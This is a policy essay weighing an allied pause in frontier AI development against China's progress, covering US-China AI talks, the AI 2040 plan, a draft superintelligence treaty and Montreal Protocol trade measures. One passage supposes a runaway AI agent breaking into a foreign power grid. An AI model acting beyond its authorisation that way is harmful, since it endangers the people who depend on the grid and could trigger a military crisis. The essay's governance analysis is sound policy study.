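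Downloadable weights are harder to allow for. If an allied company published the weights of a model at the level where A stopped, D would reach that level at once, so a halt has to cover such releases even from companies that are otherwise free to continue. If D reached that level itself and published its model's weights, every developer in the world could start from there. At D's normal speed, an allied halt therefore gives at most 39 weeks of protection against whatever made A stop. The allies would have to use those weeks to find a safeguard, prepare defences or persuade China to stop too.

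### Whether a few weeks of lead matter

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks with China, wants American laboratories to keep their lead. He calls it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A 31-week lead over D would give allied hospitals and banks 4 more weeks than a 27-week lead to repair their software with a new model before D has an equally capable one. But they gain nothing from a model that its developer is withholding.

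Each week of a developer's lead would matter more if AI research sped up. Suppose progress doubles in speed for any developer that reaches a certain capability. If A reaches it 27 weeks before D, A will have made 54 weeks' worth of ordinary progress by the time D gets there. With a lead of 31 weeks, A will have made 62 weeks' worth. The 4 extra weeks of lead give A 8 extra weeks of progress, and that difference would keep growing if progress accelerated again. People who expect AI to improve itself soon therefore have the most reason to care about a small lead, and they are also the most worried about what happens if nobody slows down.

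Others doubt that being first matters so much. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained power from general-purpose technologies mainly by spreading them through the economy, and that this takes decades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemical science, but the United States gained more from machine tools because it trained many engineers to use them. If AI follows the same pattern, one laboratory's lead of a few weeks over another will hardly affect the balance of power, and the number of chips available to run the models may matter more. However, Ding's cases can't settle what would happen if AI could do its own research, because none of the technologies he studied could.

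Neither view gives a strong reason to oppose a 12-week allied halt. If AI spreads slowly, 4 weeks matter little. If AI is about to improve itself, those weeks are valuable, but the danger that justified the halt is probably greater too. On both views, the objection to a year-long halt is stronger, because the allies would give up their entire lead unless China slowed down.

### What Amodei, Trump and Beijing want

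Amodei favours keeping advanced chips from China while talking to its government. He reasons that a larger lead gives democracies more time to be careful, but only an agreement can restrain a developer outside their laws. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated strategy needn't sacrifice America's lead. In the hypothetical case, the allies lead D by 39 weeks. If they halted for a year, D would overtake them at normal speed but still be 13 weeks behind at half speed. If they halted for two years, D would overtake them even at half speed. Gaining two years therefore seems to depend on China's cooperation, which the chip controls make harder to get.

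President Trump wants to stay ahead in AI and rejects international rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called AI "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said he and President Xi Jinping both want regulations. He may mean national rules, which would fit his other remarks. He has agreed to discuss risks but has not offered to slow down.

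The Chinese government says it wants AI to stay under human control, and it supports talks, but it objects to the chip controls. On 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules. The state newspaper Global Times treats settling the dispute as one condition for better relations. In its article *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization argued that the United States must take concrete steps to undo the harm it had caused.

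China has another reason to be wary of a joint halt. If all four developers stopped on the same day, D would stay 39 weeks behind, which Beijing could see as a way to make American leadership permanent. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

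### The talks since September 2026

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI.

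An incident channel could stop a runaway AI agent from causing a military crisis. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that it was not a deliberate attack. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to pass on.

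*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives some idea of what Beijing wanted from the next round of talks. It proposed a shared classification of risks, including a common definition of a major risk, as well as deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. It also called for China and more countries to take a full part in AI governance. The shared classification and definition would help with a halt, because governments can't agree to stop at a dangerous level until they agree on what is dangerous.

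Bessent said in early November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting included that agreement, so it will be hard to hold either government to it.

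Officials set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi are also due to meet at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

By the Shenzhen meeting, the two governments had announced nothing that would limit training or release, or oblige either country to respond to the other's halt. McGuire suspects the September results are already close to the most the relationship allows. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

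A smaller request might have a better chance. While A, B and C are halted, their governments could ask China to promise that D will not pass the level where A stopped. At normal speed D wouldn't reach that level for 39 weeks, so China could keep a 26-week promise without slowing D's efforts to catch up. For the same reason, the promise would be weak evidence of good faith. But the United States and China could use the time to agree on tests and try out inspections before either had much to hide. Washington would have to accept a shrinking lead in return for a limit on the danger.

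### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published a more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040*. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project presents this plan, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction, though it thinks the plan plausible enough to aim for.

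The scenario reverses the order this section has assumed so far, because the international agreement comes before serious regulation at home. Three of its measures are designed for two governments that don't trust each other:

1. The countries refit their AI chips so that they can run models but not train frontier ones.
2. All AI research becomes public. This makes secret work easier to notice and gives a company less reason to improve its models, since its rivals get the results too.
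3. Each side accepts "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to AI chips meant to discourage either country from breaking the agreement and racing ahead.

The third measure deals with a danger that grows with the length of the agreement. If companies keep buying chips but train nothing large, their unused capacity builds up. If each country's stock of chips doubled every year, each would have 32 times as many after five years, and if the agreement then collapsed, both could begin training at a scale nobody had tried before. A 12-week halt carries much less of this risk.

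Public research also changes what the agreement offers China. In the hypothetical case, D would stop 39 weeks behind but gain access to the methods that put A ahead. In Stafford and Trager's model of a pact between leader and laggard, the leader similarly shares discoveries in return for restraint. Giving China A's methods is a disadvantage for the United States, unless China would have stolen them anyway. AI Futures Project accepts that publishing everything would be less attractive if only the United States did it.

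AI Futures Project estimates that an American slowdown can last about a year at most before China catches up, while an international agreement could last for years or even decades. A long agreement gives governments time to replace crude limits with careful assessments of each project's risk. But the group concedes that the United States and China would take longer to agree on auditors than Washington would take to choose them alone, and that chips outside the agreement would remain a threat. If the two countries had to act without preparation, each might need to switch off most of its AI chips temporarily. That would cut off services people already use, so it would be much harder to defend in public than a delay in new models.

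### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that considers superintelligence a likely cause of human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations and any later round of training above 10^23. Smaller runs, down to 10^22 operations, would need monitoring. People could keep using existing AI.

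Training GPT-4, a model from 2023, took an estimated 20 to 30 times as much computing as the draft would allow. If everyone complied, none of the four developers could train a new frontier model, so A would have nothing to fear from B, C or D.

The draft would also require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, 16 of them would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Someone hiding a group just below the limit could therefore make little progress, unless better algorithms reduced the computing needed, so the draft prohibits some research as well as large training runs. The research ban would be much harder to enforce, because a researcher can come up with a better algorithm without a data centre.

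Countries that refused to join would lose access to chips. If one of them pursued superintelligence anyway, members could take "protective actions", which could include force in an extreme case. Having China as a founder makes such threats less dangerous than in an agreement among democracies, because the targets would have less power to retaliate. A mistaken report could still lead to war.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Neither their draft nor Plan A could be ready in time for a 12-week halt that began this winter. In the hypothetical case, though, bringing D in on the first day would leave A 39 weeks ahead instead of 27. A country worried about its lead therefore has the most reason to want China included.

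### What the Montreal Protocol did to outsiders

Members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987 faced a similar problem. They agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. If production had moved to countries outside the treaty, members would have lost the business without saving the ozone layer.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. By 1993, they also could not export CFCs to non-members or import listed products containing CFCs from them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Developing countries could delay their cuts by ten years, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to help pay for those cuts. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

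The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade limits made membership spread, because each new member meant that countries still outside lost another market. Suppose a country saves $300 million a year by staying out but would lose $1 billion a year if every foreign market closed to its products. It does better to join once members make up more than 30 per cent of its foreign market. As in an assurance game, the important thing is to get enough countries to join to pass that threshold. The fund and the grace period also helped membership spread.

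The same calculation gives a different result for D. Suppose D earns $2 billion a year from foreign sales, and China's government thinks that overtaking the United States would be worth $20 billion a year. China would then do better to stay out of the agreement, even if every other country closed its market to D. Countries had less reason to stay out of the agreement on CFCs, because a country that kept making them could gain only cheaper refrigerators.

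Chips are the obvious equivalent of the CFCs that members refused to export, but the United States already keeps its best chips from China, so it has less left to withhold. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy, and they need a licence for it. Bessent says they have ordered few of them while China builds its own supply. Washington could offer to relax the controls if China joined, but D could then use the extra chips for training. The inference-only chips proposed for the hardwired pause would avoid this problem, because they would let China use AI more without helping it reach the frontier faster, but mass production is years away.

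Import bans would also be hard to apply. Customs officers could recognise a refrigerator that contained CFCs. In 1993, though, the Montreal members decided that it wasn't feasible to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with the chemicals. A car designed with the help of D's model would pose the same difficulty, and a downloadable model doesn't pass through customs.

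The method should work better on countries that import most of their chips and have no realistic chance of leading in AI. Such a country might otherwise invite B to move its training there during a halt. If joining the alliance guaranteed chips and access to members' models, and refusing meant losing both, the country would expect to lose more than it gained by hosting a single developer. The alliance could make the offer before any halt began, while the country still had nothing to gain from refusing.

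Two other parts of the protocol may suit China better than its trade bans. The grace period let developing countries increase their use of CFCs for a while. A ceiling at A's level would similarly let D continue until it reached that level. The protocol also let members trade normally with a non-member that proved it was meeting the same limits. A halt agreement with that clause would let China comply without joining a coalition that democracies had designed, and the allies would judge D by what inspectors found in its data centres.
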